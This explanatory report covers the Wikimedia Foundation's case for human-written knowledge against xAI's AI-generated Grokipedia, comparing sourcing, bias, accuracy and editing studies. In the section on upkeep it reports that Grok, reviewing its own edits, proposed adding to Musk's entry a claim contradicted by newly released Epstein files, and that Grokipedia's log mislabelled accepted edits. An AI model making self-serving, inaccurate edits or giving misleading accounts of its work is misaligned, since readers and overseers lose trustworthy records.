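# The Wikimedia Foundation's case for human-written knowledge against Grokipedia and other AI-generated encyclopedias

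## What the Wikimedia Foundation said when Grokipedia launched

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and maintain. Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger launched it on 15 January 2001, and the Wikimedia Foundation, a nonprofit in San Francisco, has hosted it since 2003. On 27 October 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI launched a competitor, Grokipedia, whose articles come from Grok, the company's large language model. A large language model learns from very large amounts of text (its training data) to predict, and so produce, text. The Foundation responded within a day, and over the following weeks it argued more generally that AI depends on knowledge that people write and keep up to date.

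### Wikipedia and the people who speak for it

Nearly 250,000 volunteers maintain about 65 million Wikipedia articles, according to Foundation figures in PPC Land's *Wikipedia turns 25 with eyes on AI survival and tech partnerships* (2026). More than seven million of those articles are in English. Almost anyone can edit, the site keeps a public history of each article, and editors who disagree argue until they reach a consensus. One of their own rules is verifiability, which means that readers must be able to check what an article says against a published, reliable source. The text has a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-SA, that lets anyone, including companies, copy and adapt an article if they give credit and release their own version under the same terms. People in the Wikimedia movement often describe the result as a knowledge commons, a body of knowledge that anyone may use and that a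 community looks after.

According to the New York Times article *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026), about 600 people work for the Foundation, some of them as contractors, and its budget is $208.6 million. It pays Wikipedia's bills and keeps the site running, but it does not write the articles or decide what they say. So when a Foundation spokesperson praises Wikipedia's policies, they are describing rules that other people made and enforce.

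National chapters, such as Wikimedia Deutschland in Germany and Wikimedia CH in Switzerland, are separate associations that speak for themselves, though their views can be similar to the Foundation's. Anna Jobin, vice-president of the Swiss chapter's board, told a roundtable that the reliability and trust that come from collective work cannot be transferred to machines, according to Open Future's *Collective intelligence vs artificial intelligence* (2026).

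Wikipedia co-founder Wales sits on the Foundation's board and comments on AI often, but, as Wilmot (2026) points out in *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?*, he has no special editorial privileges. In November 2025 he publicly criticized the article "Gaza genocide" as falling short of neutrality and proposed a new opening. Editors objected strongly, and one replied that Wales "is just an editor". The other co-founder, Sanger, left the project in 2002 and has become one of its best-known critics. He welcomed Grokipedia and warned that it could threaten Wikipedia's relevance unless Wikipedia reformed.

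### Where Grokipedia came from

Musk had complained about Wikipedia for years before building an alternative. In December 2024 he called it "Wokepedia" on X, his social network, and he has urged followers to withhold donations. He objected to its use of outlets such as The New York Times and NPR as sources, according to *Elon Musk’s ‘Grokipedia’ cites Wikipedia as a source* (Paoli, 2025). He also objected to its wording, such as its description of the murdered political activist Charlie Kirk as "far-right" and a conspiracy theorist.

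The plan for an encyclopedia came out of the All-In technology podcast's conference in September 2025. Musk said there that Grok could take a source such as a Wikipedia page, work out "what is true, partially true or false, or missing", and then rewrite the page to remove the falsehoods, correct the half-truths and add missing context. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, suggested publishing the results under the name Grokipedia. At the end of the month Sacks accused Wikipedia of political bias, and a day later Musk announced that xAI was building the site.

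Grokipedia went online on 27 October as version 0.1, with 885,279 articles. Musk wrote that he thought even this early version was better than Wikipedia. Four days later he said on the All-In podcast that his team had told Grok to go through the top one million Wikipedia articles and then "add, modify and delete", using whatever else was publicly available online. Many of the pages carried a notice that xAI had adapted the content from Wikipedia under CC BY-SA.

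Readers cannot edit Grokipedia directly, but registered users can suggest changes. When Tuquero (2025) reviewed the site for the fact-checking organization PolitiFact in *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*, it was unclear whether a person or Grok decided on these suggestions. Grok has handled them itself since version 0.2 (21 November 2025). Early accounts conflict on how much of the editing was visible. NPR reported that users could see an article's edit history, Tuquero found no such feature, and The Verge found a list of completed edits on only a few pages, without naming who had proposed or made them.

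### The statement of 28 October 2025

The day after the launch, Foundation spokesperson Lauren Dickinson gave a statement to the technology site The Verge, which printed it in full at the end of *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia contains copied Wikipedia pages*. NPR quoted the statement's central lines in *What Wikipedia and Grokipedia are saying about each other* (Michigan Public). A Foundation representative also gave much the same words to The National, which published them on 3 November in *Wikipedia responds to Grokipedia and Musk's allegations of bias* (Combs, 2025).

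Dickinson began with the caveat that the Foundation was still working out how Grokipedia functioned. The statement does not mention Musk or discuss any particular Grokipedia article. Most of it describes Wikipedia, and readers could draw the contrast themselves.

Dickinson wrote that, unlike "newer projects", Wikipedia has "transparent policies, rigorous volunteer oversight, and a strong culture of continuous improvement". Its rules on sourcing and neutrality are public, as is the record of who changed an article and when. Volunteers check new edits and undo bad ones, and some have additional permissions for dealing with people who misbehave.

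Dickinson described Wikipedia as an encyclopedia that informs its readers "without promoting a particular point of view", which answers Musk's charge of bias without repeating it. Neutrality on Wikipedia involves giving some sources more weight than others. Wales said on CNN that November that a peer-reviewed medical paper, for example, would count for more than a claim in a tabloid. Musk disputes this weighting when he objects to Wikipedia's preferred news outlets, so the two sides disagree about what a neutral article would look like as well as about whether Wikipedia's articles are neutral.

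The statement's best-known line is that Wikipedia's knowledge "is – and always will be – human". Dickinson added that people from all backgrounds build "a neutral, living record of human understanding" through open collaboration and consensus. "Human" here refers to who gathers the knowledge and argues over it. Editors have long accepted simple, carefully controlled bots but remain broadly resistant to generative AI, according to Impact of Social Sciences' *Grokipedia falls flat but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia* (2025). The Foundation cannot keep the promise of "always will be" alone, since volunteers set editorial policy.

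Dickinson wrote that AI companies rely on this human-created knowledge to generate content, and that "even Grokipedia needs Wikipedia to exist". Dickinson did not specify whether the second claim meant that xAI could not have produced Grokipedia's first version without Wikipedia's articles, or that Grokipedia will continue to need them.

The Foundation said in its statement that Wikipedia is the only top website run by a nonprofit, and that its independence, "with no ads and no data-selling", distinguishes it from commercial alternatives. The Foundation does charge large companies for faster bulk access to Wikipedia's content through a subsidiary, Wikimedia Enterprise, so "data-selling" presumably refers to readers' personal data.

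Dickinson ended by saying that there had been many experiments with alternative versions of Wikipedia, and that they did not interfere with the Foundation's work or mission. Dickinson named none, but possible examples include Google's short-lived Knol, which was meant to collect articles from experts and ordinary users; Conservapedia, a conservative alternative launched in 2006; and Ruwiki, a Russian version launched in 2023 that is friendly to the government in Moscow. People wrote or edited all of these, whereas a model writes Grokipedia, so the earlier cases are an imperfect guide.

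### From the pop-up to the anniversary

A fundraising message carried the same themes to a far larger audience. *Wikipedia Throws Shade at Elon Musk’s New Grokipedia* (Thitu, 2025) quotes the pop-up that visitors from the United States were seeing on Wikipedia by 30 October. The pop-up described Wikipedia as "the internet we were promised, created by people, not by machines". It conceded that Wikipedia was not perfect but said it was not there to push a point of view, and that it belonged to a nonprofit, "not a giant technology company or a billionaire". The message named neither Musk nor Grokipedia, but journalists took it as a reply to both, and Ground News' *Wikipedia Takes an Apparent Jab at Elon Musk and Grokipedia* shows how quickly this interpretation spread. The evidence for that reading is the timing and the word "billionaire". The message was also an appeal for the donations that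 Musk had urged people to withhold.

On 28 October the Foundation was still trying to understand how Grokipedia worked. Its tone was sharper on 6 November, when Selena Deckelmann, its chief product and technology officer, emailed a statement to PolitiFact. Deckelmann repeated that even Grokipedia needs Wikipedia to exist, and complained that such sites took only the parts they wanted from the volunteers' work, "filtering it through opaque and unaccountable algorithms". Deckelmann added that Grokipedia relied on rapid AI generation "with limited transparency and oversight", whereas Wikipedia's processes were open to public review.

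Deckelmann also said in the statement that Wikipedia's content is open by design and that "we expect it will be used in good faith to educate". This expectation goes beyond the CC BY-SA licence, which requires credit and the same terms for adaptations, but not good faith or an educational purpose. Deckelmann's complaint was therefore much more about how xAI used the articles than about its right to use them.

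On 10 November the Foundation broadened its argument from Grokipedia to the AI industry as a whole in a post on why "in the AI era, Wikipedia has never been more valuable" (quoted in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Grapples With New Challenges From AI*). It argued that generative models are good at summarizing but cannot themselves research, verify or debate facts. "AI cannot exist without the human effort" behind open, nonprofit sources such as Wikipedia, it wrote (quoted in The Decoder's *Wikipedia calls for fair licensing as AI companies rely on its content*). The post described Wikipedia as "one of the highest-quality datasets in the world for training AI". eWeek's *Wikipedia Tells AI Firms to Stop Scraping and Pay* (2025) summarized the argument as being that even the most advanced model depends on the documented work of human editors.

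The post also warned that AI models need knowledge that people continually update and risk becoming less accurate without it, as The Daily Star's *Wikipedia asks AI firms to stop scraping and pay up* (2025) reported. Dickinson's statement had not included this warning, and in October the Foundation had spoken of material that AI companies were already using. The post also asked AI developers to credit Wikipedia and pay for heavy use.

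The Foundation had practical reasons to give that warning and argue for human work even before Grokipedia launched. Earlier in October, it had reported that human page views were down 8% from the year before, and attributed the fall to generative AI and social media. It cautioned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*.

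The Foundation opened its Wikipedia 25 campaign on the encyclopedia's anniversary, 15 January 2026, and made its case for human-written knowledge through individual volunteers. The campaign included a digital time capsule, but its centrepiece was a video series about the volunteers. *Wikipedia marks 25 years of knowledge at its finest* (2026), the African edition of the press release, announced that one of them was from Nigeria. The Foundation called Wikipedia's content "human-powered knowledge", and its chief executive at the time, Maryana Iskander, credited the encyclopedia's survival to "the people behind it", in the version of the release that RightThisMinute (2026) carried. A campaign spokesperson told Marketing Brew, in *Wikipedia's 25th anniversary is a celebration of human knowledge* (2026), that the aim was to show that the volunteers' work is essential and needs support as AI spreads.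 Wikimedia Enterprise also marked the anniversary by announcing agreements with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity. The Foundation presented celebrating human authors and selling AI companies better access to their work as parts of one plan for keeping Wikipedia going.

### The messages during 2026

Wales made the harshest comments about Grokipedia through the rest of the year. Gizmodo's *An Unbothered Jimmy Wales Calls Grokipedia a ‘Cartoon Imitation’ of Wikipedia* reported that he dismissed it as a "cartoon imitation" of Wikipedia at India's AI Impact Summit in February. On 22 June he told AFP that Wikipedia did not trust AI enough to let it edit articles directly. He acknowledged that newer models made up less, but said the problem was still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

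Wales gave a fuller reason to Fortune (2026) in August, saying that the errors are believable. Nobody would accept that Taylor Swift was the first person on Mars, but a wrong name for a relative or an invented album could easily go unnoticed. On the German Wikipedia, a new contributor had added references to books that did not exist. At first, the ISBNs looked mistyped. The contributor had asked an AI tool for references without realizing that it could invent them.

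The Foundation's leadership talked more about how other services depend on Wikipedia than about Grokipedia. Bernadette Meehan, who succeeded Iskander in January, said in her first interview as chief executive that "Wikipedia underpins everything that we have on the internet". She asked how to keep the project alive, and invited those who see bias in it to become editors. Later in July, at Wikimania, the movement's annual conference, the Foundation set out a strategy to keep the encyclopedia from vanishing behind chatbots (Claessens, 2026, *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?*). Shani Evenstein Sigalov, introducing Wales on a panel that month, said Wikipedia had "never been more used, but never been less visited" (archive.tw, 2026). In December 2026 Wilmot described much the same situation, in which chatbots increasingly repeat Wikipedia's content,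 making the encyclopedia more important but also drawing more political attacks on it.

Over these fourteen months the Foundation has claimed that an encyclopedia edited by volunteers in the open, under public rules, is more trustworthy than one written by an AI model. It has also claimed that AI products, including Grokipedia, depend on the knowledge that Wikipedia's volunteers produce, and that AI models will become less accurate if people stop creating and updating that knowledge.

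## Does open editing by volunteers make an encyclopedia more reliable?

The Foundation's claim about trust combines three features of Wikipedia: people write the articles, anyone can see how an article was written and edited, and editors check it against published sources. An encyclopedia can have one of these without the others. Encyclopaedia Britannica had expert authors and fact-checkers, but readers could not watch them work. Grokipedia's article on "Monday" at launch was a 96% match for Wikipedia's, according to a plagiarism checker that Tuquero used, so most of its wording was still human, but it had none of the original's 22 references.

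### One disputed sentence on two sites

Grokipedia also copied Wikipedia's article on the Canadian singer Feist and added that her father had died in May 2021. Tuquero found that the cited source was Vice's 2017 ranking of Canadian indie rock songs. The date may be correct, but nobody could confirm it from an article published four years earlier.

On Wikipedia, a reader who noticed such a sentence could usually delete it immediately. The article's public history would record the deletion, the time and the account responsible, and show the old and new wording side by side. Whoever had added the sentence could restore it just as quickly, and a third editor could reverse that. Editors would then expect both sides to discuss the dispute on the talk page, the article's public discussion page. Under the sourcing rule, the person who wanted to keep the sentence would have to find a source for it,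 such as an obituary. If the two kept reversing each other, an administrator (a volunteer with extra permissions) could lock the page or block one of them. The losing argument would stay on the talk page or in its archive.

To suggest a change on Grokipedia, a reader highlights a sentence, clicks "Suggest Edit" and fills in a form, where they can also add new wording and sources (The Verge, *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*). Grok then accepts or rejects the suggestion and generates an explanation. In the first months, the median suggestion received a decision in about three minutes (DiResta and Robertson, 2026, *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*).

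A reader who disagrees with Grokipedia's decision on a suggested edit can only try to persuade Grok. The journalist Charlie Savage describes one such attempt in *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (2026). After he blogged about errors in a Grokipedia article, a Wikipedia editor known as Belmont, who had already submitted over 100 suggestions to Grokipedia, offered to try to get them fixed. Belmont asked Grok to read the post, confirm that it was accurate and make the corrections. DiResta, who has an entry on both sites, writes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that on Grokipedia "you're talking to a bot", whereas on Wikipedia people can present evidence to human editors and appeal.

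Accounts of Grokipedia's edit history conflict partly because the site kept changing. In launch week, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, found a public log of Grok's changes only on pages that carried the Wikipedia licence notice. So what reviewers saw depended partly on which page they opened, although Tuquero saw no history two weeks later, even on pages with the notice. A live feed of edits across the whole site was working on 12 January 2026, but by 5 March its address returned an error. In August, DiResta and Robertson described a log on each article that listed suggestions and their outcomes. Readers could still see requests and decisions in November, according to Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, but Wikipedia shows every change and more about who made it.

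### How human is Wikipedia?

Programs have written parts of Wikipedia since 2002, when a bot called rambot turned US census data into short articles about towns. By 2009 bots were making about 16% of the edits on English Wikipedia, according to *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026). Most of these bots did routine work such as undoing vandalism and repairing links, but a bot called Lsjbot created most of the articles in the Cebuano and Waray editions, on subjects such as species and rivers. Lsjbot is not a language model, and volunteers must approve a bot before it runs. Since programs wrote some of the text, the promise that Wikipedia "always will be human" is easier to defend if it means that people decide what programs may do and take responsibility for the result.

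The Foundation's AI strategy of April 2025 fits that reading. It proposed AI tools to help volunteers moderate, translate and train newcomers, and left decisions about content to people. In June, however, the Foundation began testing AI-generated summaries of articles. Editors objected, one calling it a "ghastly idea", and the Foundation halted the rollout the same month. In this case, the volunteers kept generated text away from readers, against the Foundation's plan.

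Volunteers on English Wikipedia then tightened their rules. Under a guideline of 24 November 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), editors were not to use language models to create new articles from scratch. On 20 March 2026 the volunteers extended this to generating or rewriting any article content, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Quartz reported the vote as 40 to 2. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the change, was worried about AI agents as well as people pasting in AI-generated text. Earlier in March, a suspected bot named TomWikiAssist had written several articles, according to Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026).

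The ban has two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content, according to the text that Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reproduced. They may also use one to translate articles from other languages if they know the original language well enough to check the result. Some editors wanted a stricter rule, and German Wikipedia had already adopted a broader ban with the support of almost two-thirds of voters, as Heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reported.

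Enforcing these rules is harder than adopting them. Under the English rule, reviewers should not rely on writing style alone, since some people naturally write like a chatbot. Princeton researchers estimated that AI had helped create about 5% of some 3,000 new English articles from August 2024, and nobody can be sure that editors have found all such text since.

### What the comparisons measured

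The broadest comparison of the two encyclopedias covers almost all of Grokipedia's first version. Triedman and Mantzarlis, both at Cornell Tech, collected 883,858 articles between 28 and 30 October 2025 and matched them by title with Wikipedia's. They cut each article into short passages, used a model to turn every passage into a set of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how close the matching passages were. Pages with the Creative Commons notice, 56% of the total, averaged 90% similarity to Wikipedia. The others averaged 77%. (These figures describe closeness of meaning, so 90% similarity does not mean that nine words in ten are the same.)

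Triedman and Mantzarlis also found that Grokipedia used weaker sources than Wikipedia. They compared the two using a list on which Wikipedia's editors rate frequently discussed sources. Sources rated "generally reliable" received 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7% of Grokipedia's. At least one blacklisted source was cited in 0.6% of Wikipedia's articles and 5.5% of Grokipedia's. Among pages without the licence notice, the shares were 0.9% and 11.7%.

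Musk rejects Wikipedia's judgment of sources, so this test alone would not settle much. The researchers therefore repeated it with reliability scores that combine several outside ratings of news sites. Wikipedia again came out ahead, with 27.4% of its citations going to higher-scoring sites, compared with 21.3% of Grokipedia's. The lowest-scoring sites, including the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront, made up only about 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations. Triedman is a part-time contractor at the Foundation's subsidiary Wikimedia Enterprise, and states that the work was independent of it.

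In this launch-week collection, Grokipedia cited about twice as many sources as Wikipedia, while other researchers found that it cites fewer per word. Both findings can be true because Grokipedia's articles are much longer. For example, if a Wikipedia article has 1,000 words and 35 references, and Grokipedia's version has 4,000 words and 70 references, Grokipedia's has twice as many references but half as many per thousand words. A reader checking a particular sentence in the Grokipedia version is therefore less likely to find a reference beside it.

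Grokipedia does not have more citations than Wikipedia on the articles that Wikipedia's editors have worked on most. Mehdizadeh and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of these articles in September 2026. Wikipedia's versions were long and densely sourced, averaging 336.7 citations per article against Grokipedia's 257.5, and 34.0 per thousand words against 21.8. Grokipedia's citations also increased almost in proportion to article length, at about 21 per thousand words, while Wikipedia's varied far more between articles.

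The two studies seem to disagree about which encyclopedia relies more on scholarship. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 19 academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited and two among Wikipedia's. Mehdizadeh and colleagues found that academic work's share of citations was about 2.7 times as large on Wikipedia as on Grokipedia. The studies used different samples and methods. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the cited work rather than the site hosting it, so a scholarly book on Google Books counted as academic. About a tenth of Wikipedia's citations in their sample link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive, and a count of websites misses the scholarship among them. Mehdizadeh and colleagues used AI models to sort the citations, and people checking a sample often disagreed about the difficult cases, so small differences between categories may not be reliable.

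In *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025) compared 17,790 of Wikipedia's 20,000 most-edited articles with their Grokipedia counterparts, scoring the news outlets each cited from left to right. Grokipedia articles that stayed close to Wikipedia showed almost no political shift, while those that diverged tended to cite outlets further to the right. The peer-reviewed version appeared in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, in May 2026. It found that 66% of the Grokipedia articles were extensively rewritten and that the rightward shift was consistent in religion, history, and literature and art, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026). Overall, both encyclopedias drew mostly on left-leaning outlets. The scores don't measure how an article uses an outlet,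 and the scale reflects American politics.

Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) found in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* that Grokipedia was more likely to rewrite Wikipedia pages that had more references or recent disputes among volunteer editors. The number of references was the strongest predictor. In the political and conspiracy-related articles they analyzed, the account of who did what to whom stayed largely the same, but the use of praise and the language of conflict changed on some topics.

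None of these four studies measured how often either encyclopedia is wrong. The evidence on accuracy comes from people who checked a few articles closely. Tuquero found unsupported or misleading additions in articles on several subjects, including a wrong book chapter in the entry on the military term "culminating point". PolitiFact later withdrew one of its examples because Grokipedia had been right about the order of the Nobel ceremony. Such checks show the kinds of mistakes Grokipedia makes, but the articles were not a random sample, so the results cannot be used to estimate an error rate.

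### Who keeps the articles up to date

Grok soon became Grokipedia's main editor as well as its reviewer. By early 2026 it was making more than three-quarters of the suggested edits, according to an analysis by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism in Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). It accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. It rejected its own proposal to add a quarrel with a Fox News host to the entry on the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, calling it a minor personal conflict. But on 31 January it suggested adding to Musk's entry that the Jeffrey Epstein files had never mentioned him, a day after the release of a batch that mentioned him several times.

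Editing on Grokipedia stopped around 24 April 2026, with no announcement from xAI. DiResta and Robertson noticed suggestions that had waited for weeks. To test whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, they submitted the simple, well-documented fact that SpaceX had gone public in June. That suggestion also stayed in the queue. They then examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decision from the previous three months, with 13,002 suggestions still waiting. Archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April showed no change in the text of any article.

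The log had also become unreliable. After a mass rewrite on 14 March, the site relabelled many accepted suggestions as "rejected", apparently because the passages they referred to had moved. Nine of ten approved edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales now appeared as rejected, although the article seemed to contain the changes.

Grokipedia also had volunteers by then. Thirteen people had submitted nearly 40,000 edits, or 42.6% of all the human suggestions in DiResta and Robertson's data, but they could not keep the articles current once xAI's system stopped responding. Wikipedia has a different weakness, because its upkeep depends on enough volunteers continuing to contribute. Updates to Grokipedia resumed in late September, and version 0.3 followed on 30 September with a redesigned home page. In November, Adair still found many articles out of date.

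### Bias and errors on Wikipedia

Research supports some of the complaints about Wikipedia's slant. Yasseri and Mohammadi cite earlier findings that its early articles had a political lean that weakened over time, that its coverage had gaps, and that it described people differently depending on their ideology and gender. In a 2024 analysis for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, David Rozado found that English Wikipedia tended to mention right-leaning American public figures in more negative terms than left-leaning ones.

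In *Grokipedia: a first look*, Sanger puts much of the blame on the editing process. He says that Wikipedia's "consensus" often means the decisions of a few dominant editors, that its sourcing rules exclude most conservative media, and that 85% of its most powerful editors are anonymous. Because of this anonymity, readers can use the public edit history to see which account made a change, but often not who was behind it or what interests they had. Tech Policy Press' *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again* describes another criticism, that Wikipedia treats establishment views on issues such as vaccines and climate change as correct and gives minority views too little room. This is partly a disagreement about what neutrality means, since an encyclopedia that gave every popular view equal standing would be less accurate wherever the evidence strongly favors one side.

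Sanger also asked ChatGPT to rate the introductions to eleven controversial articles from 1 (neutral) to 5 (most biased). Wikipedia averaged 3.5 and Grokipedia 2.1. Sanger had originally chosen the topics to illustrate Wikipedia's bias, and he stressed that the exercise was not scientific. A study of politicians' biographies by Vlahos and colleagues, as summarized by Mehdizadeh and colleagues, also used language models as judges but found more ideological bias on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. The result therefore appears to depend on which articles are compared and what instructions the models are given.

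Wikipedia's defenders reply that open editing makes bias visible and correctable. Mohammadi, the PNAS paper's lead author, argues that AI generation moves bias to places where people cannot easily see it. The case for visibility is strong. Anyone can read the arguments behind a disputed Wikipedia article, while Yasseri and Mohammadi point out that the prompts and settings xAI uses to produce Grokipedia are not public.

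The evidence that volunteers correct bias and errors is more mixed. In a 2012 study of Wikipedia's articles on US politics, Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu found that most had changed only mildly from their original slant. The average had moved towards neutrality mainly because newer articles leaned the other way. Factual errors can also survive. The philosopher P. D. Magnus planted false claims in Wikipedia articles for a study published in 2008, and editors removed little more than a third of them within 48 hours. Wikipedia has since gained better tools for catching vandalism, but correcting a plausible error on a little-visited page still depends on someone who knows enough to doubt it.

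An accurate Wikipedia article can still leave out things that matter. Adair, the founder of PolitiFact, found no errors in the 700-word Wikipedia article about his own career, but it covered trivial events at length and contained no criticism of his work. Grokipedia's version had 5,600 words and 32 errors, and a second article confused him with a baseball player of the same name. Adair still thought Grok had found useful details and context that Wikipedia lacked, and could add balance to articles that needed it. Sanger gave his own Grokipedia entry a "C" but also said the site's wider range of sources provided richer detail.

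### Is the problem AI writing or Grokipedia?

Some of Grokipedia's faults would probably appear in any encyclopedia that a current model writes unsupervised. The best evidence comes from Wikipedia, where AI-generated text is subject to human rules and review. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains new Wikipedia editors, reported in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* that it found more and more text with the marks of generative AI during 2025. It encourages editors to use AI to find sources and gaps in articles, but advises against pasting in chatbot text because the sources cited often fail to support it. Grokipedia's sentence about Feist's father has the same fault, although the Wikipedia editors were using other companies' tools.

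Other faults come from choices xAI made. A company could tell a model to avoid low-quality sources, keep a complete public history, let people overrule the model, and announce when it stops making updates. Yasseri and Mohammadi suspect that Grokipedia's creators also chose the rightward shift in sources, but could not test this without access to the model's instructions. Despite their criticism, DiResta and Robertson think that an AI-assisted encyclopedia with people involved could cover more subjects in greater depth.

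The comparisons do not show how much human authorship itself matters, because Grokipedia also differs from Wikipedia in its sourcing and openness. A fairer test of AI writing would put a model's drafts through Wikipedia's sourcing rules and public review, then count the remaining errors. The closest existing arrangement is English Wikipedia's translation exception, under which a model produces the draft and an editor who can read the original must check it before publishing.

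## How Grokipedia and AI companies depend on Wikipedia

Grokipedia and other AI products could depend on Wikipedia for text to copy, for training data, or for pages that chatbots look up while they answer. They could also need Wikipedia's volunteers to keep writing. The copying is easy to prove, but proving the other kinds of dependence requires knowing how well the companies could manage with other sources.

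### Copied text

CC BY-SA requires anyone who reuses Wikipedia's text to give credit, link to the licence, say whether they made changes, and release any adaptations under the same terms. They may sell the result, but they may not add legal or technical restrictions that stop others from using it as the licence allows. These terms apply only to the wording, because copyright does not protect facts. A company that uses the facts in a Wikipedia article about a volcano to write its own article has no obligations under the licence.

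Just over half of Grokipedia's launch-week pages carried the Creative Commons notice, but Musk's account of how Grok reworked Wikipedia's articles suggests that many of the others also began as Wikipedia text. If Grok kept enough of the original wording on those pages, they need the notice too. The similarity scores don't show how much wording Grok kept, because they compare meaning rather than wording.

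Grokipedia also has a file of instructions for web crawlers. According to PPC Land's *xAI launches Grokipedia with 885,279 articles as Wikipedia alternative*, the file restricts other companies' use of the site for AI but not xAI's own crawlers. This is hard to reconcile with the CC BY-SA licence on the pages xAI adapted from Wikipedia, although a request to crawlers may not count as a restriction under that licence.

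The first version of Grokipedia needed Wikipedia, but an AI-generated encyclopedia does not have to copy an existing one. For *LLMpedia* (2026), researchers had three families of models write about 1.3 million articles from memory, and 43% of the subjects had no Wikipedia article. They checked the claims against Wikipedia and selected web pages. For gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model that wrote most of the articles, 68.4% of claims were true, 1.2% were false, and the researchers could not verify the other 30.5%. LLMpedia was more accurate than Grokipedia, although its wording was only half as similar to Wikipedia's. But the models had almost certainly learned from Wikipedia during training.

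### Wikipedia as training data

Wikipedia's share of training data has fallen sharply since the first modern language models. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) lists it as 76% of the text for Google's BERT in 2018, but 3% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 4.5% for Meta's first LLaMA. These figures understate Wikipedia's influence. Johnson, Kaffee and Redi (2024), two of whom work for the Foundation, point out in *Wikimedia data for AI* that developers often give Wikipedia extra weight. Developers have also used it to choose other training text. OpenAI used Wikipedia as one of its examples of good writing when filtering web pages for GPT-3, and Meta's filter for LLaMA favored pages like those that Wikipedia cites.

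The Foundation made a stronger claim in its November 2025 post, writing that when developers try to omit Wikipedia, the resulting answers are "significantly less accurate, less diverse, and less verifiable". Techdirt and The Decoder quote the sentence, and eWeek attributes the finding to "studies", but none of the three outlets names a study.

Longpre and colleagues ran the kind of experiment needed to test the claim. They sorted the sources in the Pile, a public collection of training text, into nine groups. They trained one model on all the text and nine more, each with one group left out. They then gave every model the same extra training in answering questions and tested it on 27 sets of questions. The table shows some of the results relative to the model trained on all the text, whose score is set to zero.

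| Text removed | Share of the data | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | 1% | +0.4 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3 |
| Books | 7% | −2.7 |
| Common Crawl (a large copy of the web) | 27% | −4.8 |

Removing Wikipedia changed accuracy by only 0.3, which could be chance, since the researchers trained each model only once and the score rose slightly when they removed social media. Scores on particular tests changed more, falling by 1.3 on questions based on Wikipedia and by 5.3 on questions based on other web pages, but rising by 7.2 on another group of questions. The model without Wikipedia also produced more toxic text than any of the others.

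This experiment may underestimate Wikipedia's value. The web pages left in the data probably included copies and paraphrases of Wikipedia articles, and the extra training used questions whose answers come from Wikipedia. Longpre and colleagues did not measure whether answers became less diverse or harder to verify. Still, their results do not support the word "significantly".

An older experiment with Google's T5 model also had mixed results, which depended on how the researchers used Wikipedia's text. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), they gave T5 more of its usual training on Wikipedia text, with "virtually no effect" on its answers. Training it on Wikipedia alone made it much worse, probably because Wikipedia is too small. But T5 improved considerably when they hid key details such as names and dates in Wikipedia sentences and trained it to fill them in.

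Neither result can be applied directly to the models of 2025 and 2026. The models that Longpre and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns), far fewer than today's leading systems. AI companies seldom publish their training data, and there appears to be no public test of a recent leading model trained with and without Wikipedia. Removing Wikipedia from the training data might harm a larger model less on famous subjects, which thousands of other pages cover, and more on obscure ones. Zhu (2025) wrote in *The Value of Human Intelligence in the AI Era*, a proposal to the Wikimedia Research Fund, that the effect of human curation on model performance "remains less understood". He planned to compare a model's work when given a full Wikipedia article with its work when given only the article's references.

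The Foundation's description of Wikipedia as one of the best training datasets also fits some language editions better than others. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* filtered a large share of the text out of the non-English editions, including placeholder articles and pages in the wrong language. Models trained on the remaining text mostly did as well as or better than models trained on the unfiltered text.

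### Looking things up

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. The system finds relevant pages and adds passages from them to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from those passages, often with links. A change to Wikipedia can therefore reach a chatbot's users without any retraining. Beutler Ink's *Researchers pursue link between Wikipedia and AI* gives an example in which a photo of the reporter Maxwell Zeff replaced that of Evan Spiegel, the head of Snapchat's parent company, on Spiegel's Wikipedia page. Within 48 hours, AI platforms were showing Zeff's face to people who searched for Spiegel. (Beutler Ink is a consultancy that advises clients on Wikipedia, so it has a reason to emphasize the site's influence.)

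Chatbots can also look things up elsewhere, including on Grokipedia. The Signpost's *In the media* (2026) reported that The Guardian asked ChatGPT more than a dozen questions in January 2026 and found that it sometimes repeated Grokipedia's version where that differed from Wikipedia's. The subjects included the pay of Iran's Basij militia and the life of the historian Richard Evans.

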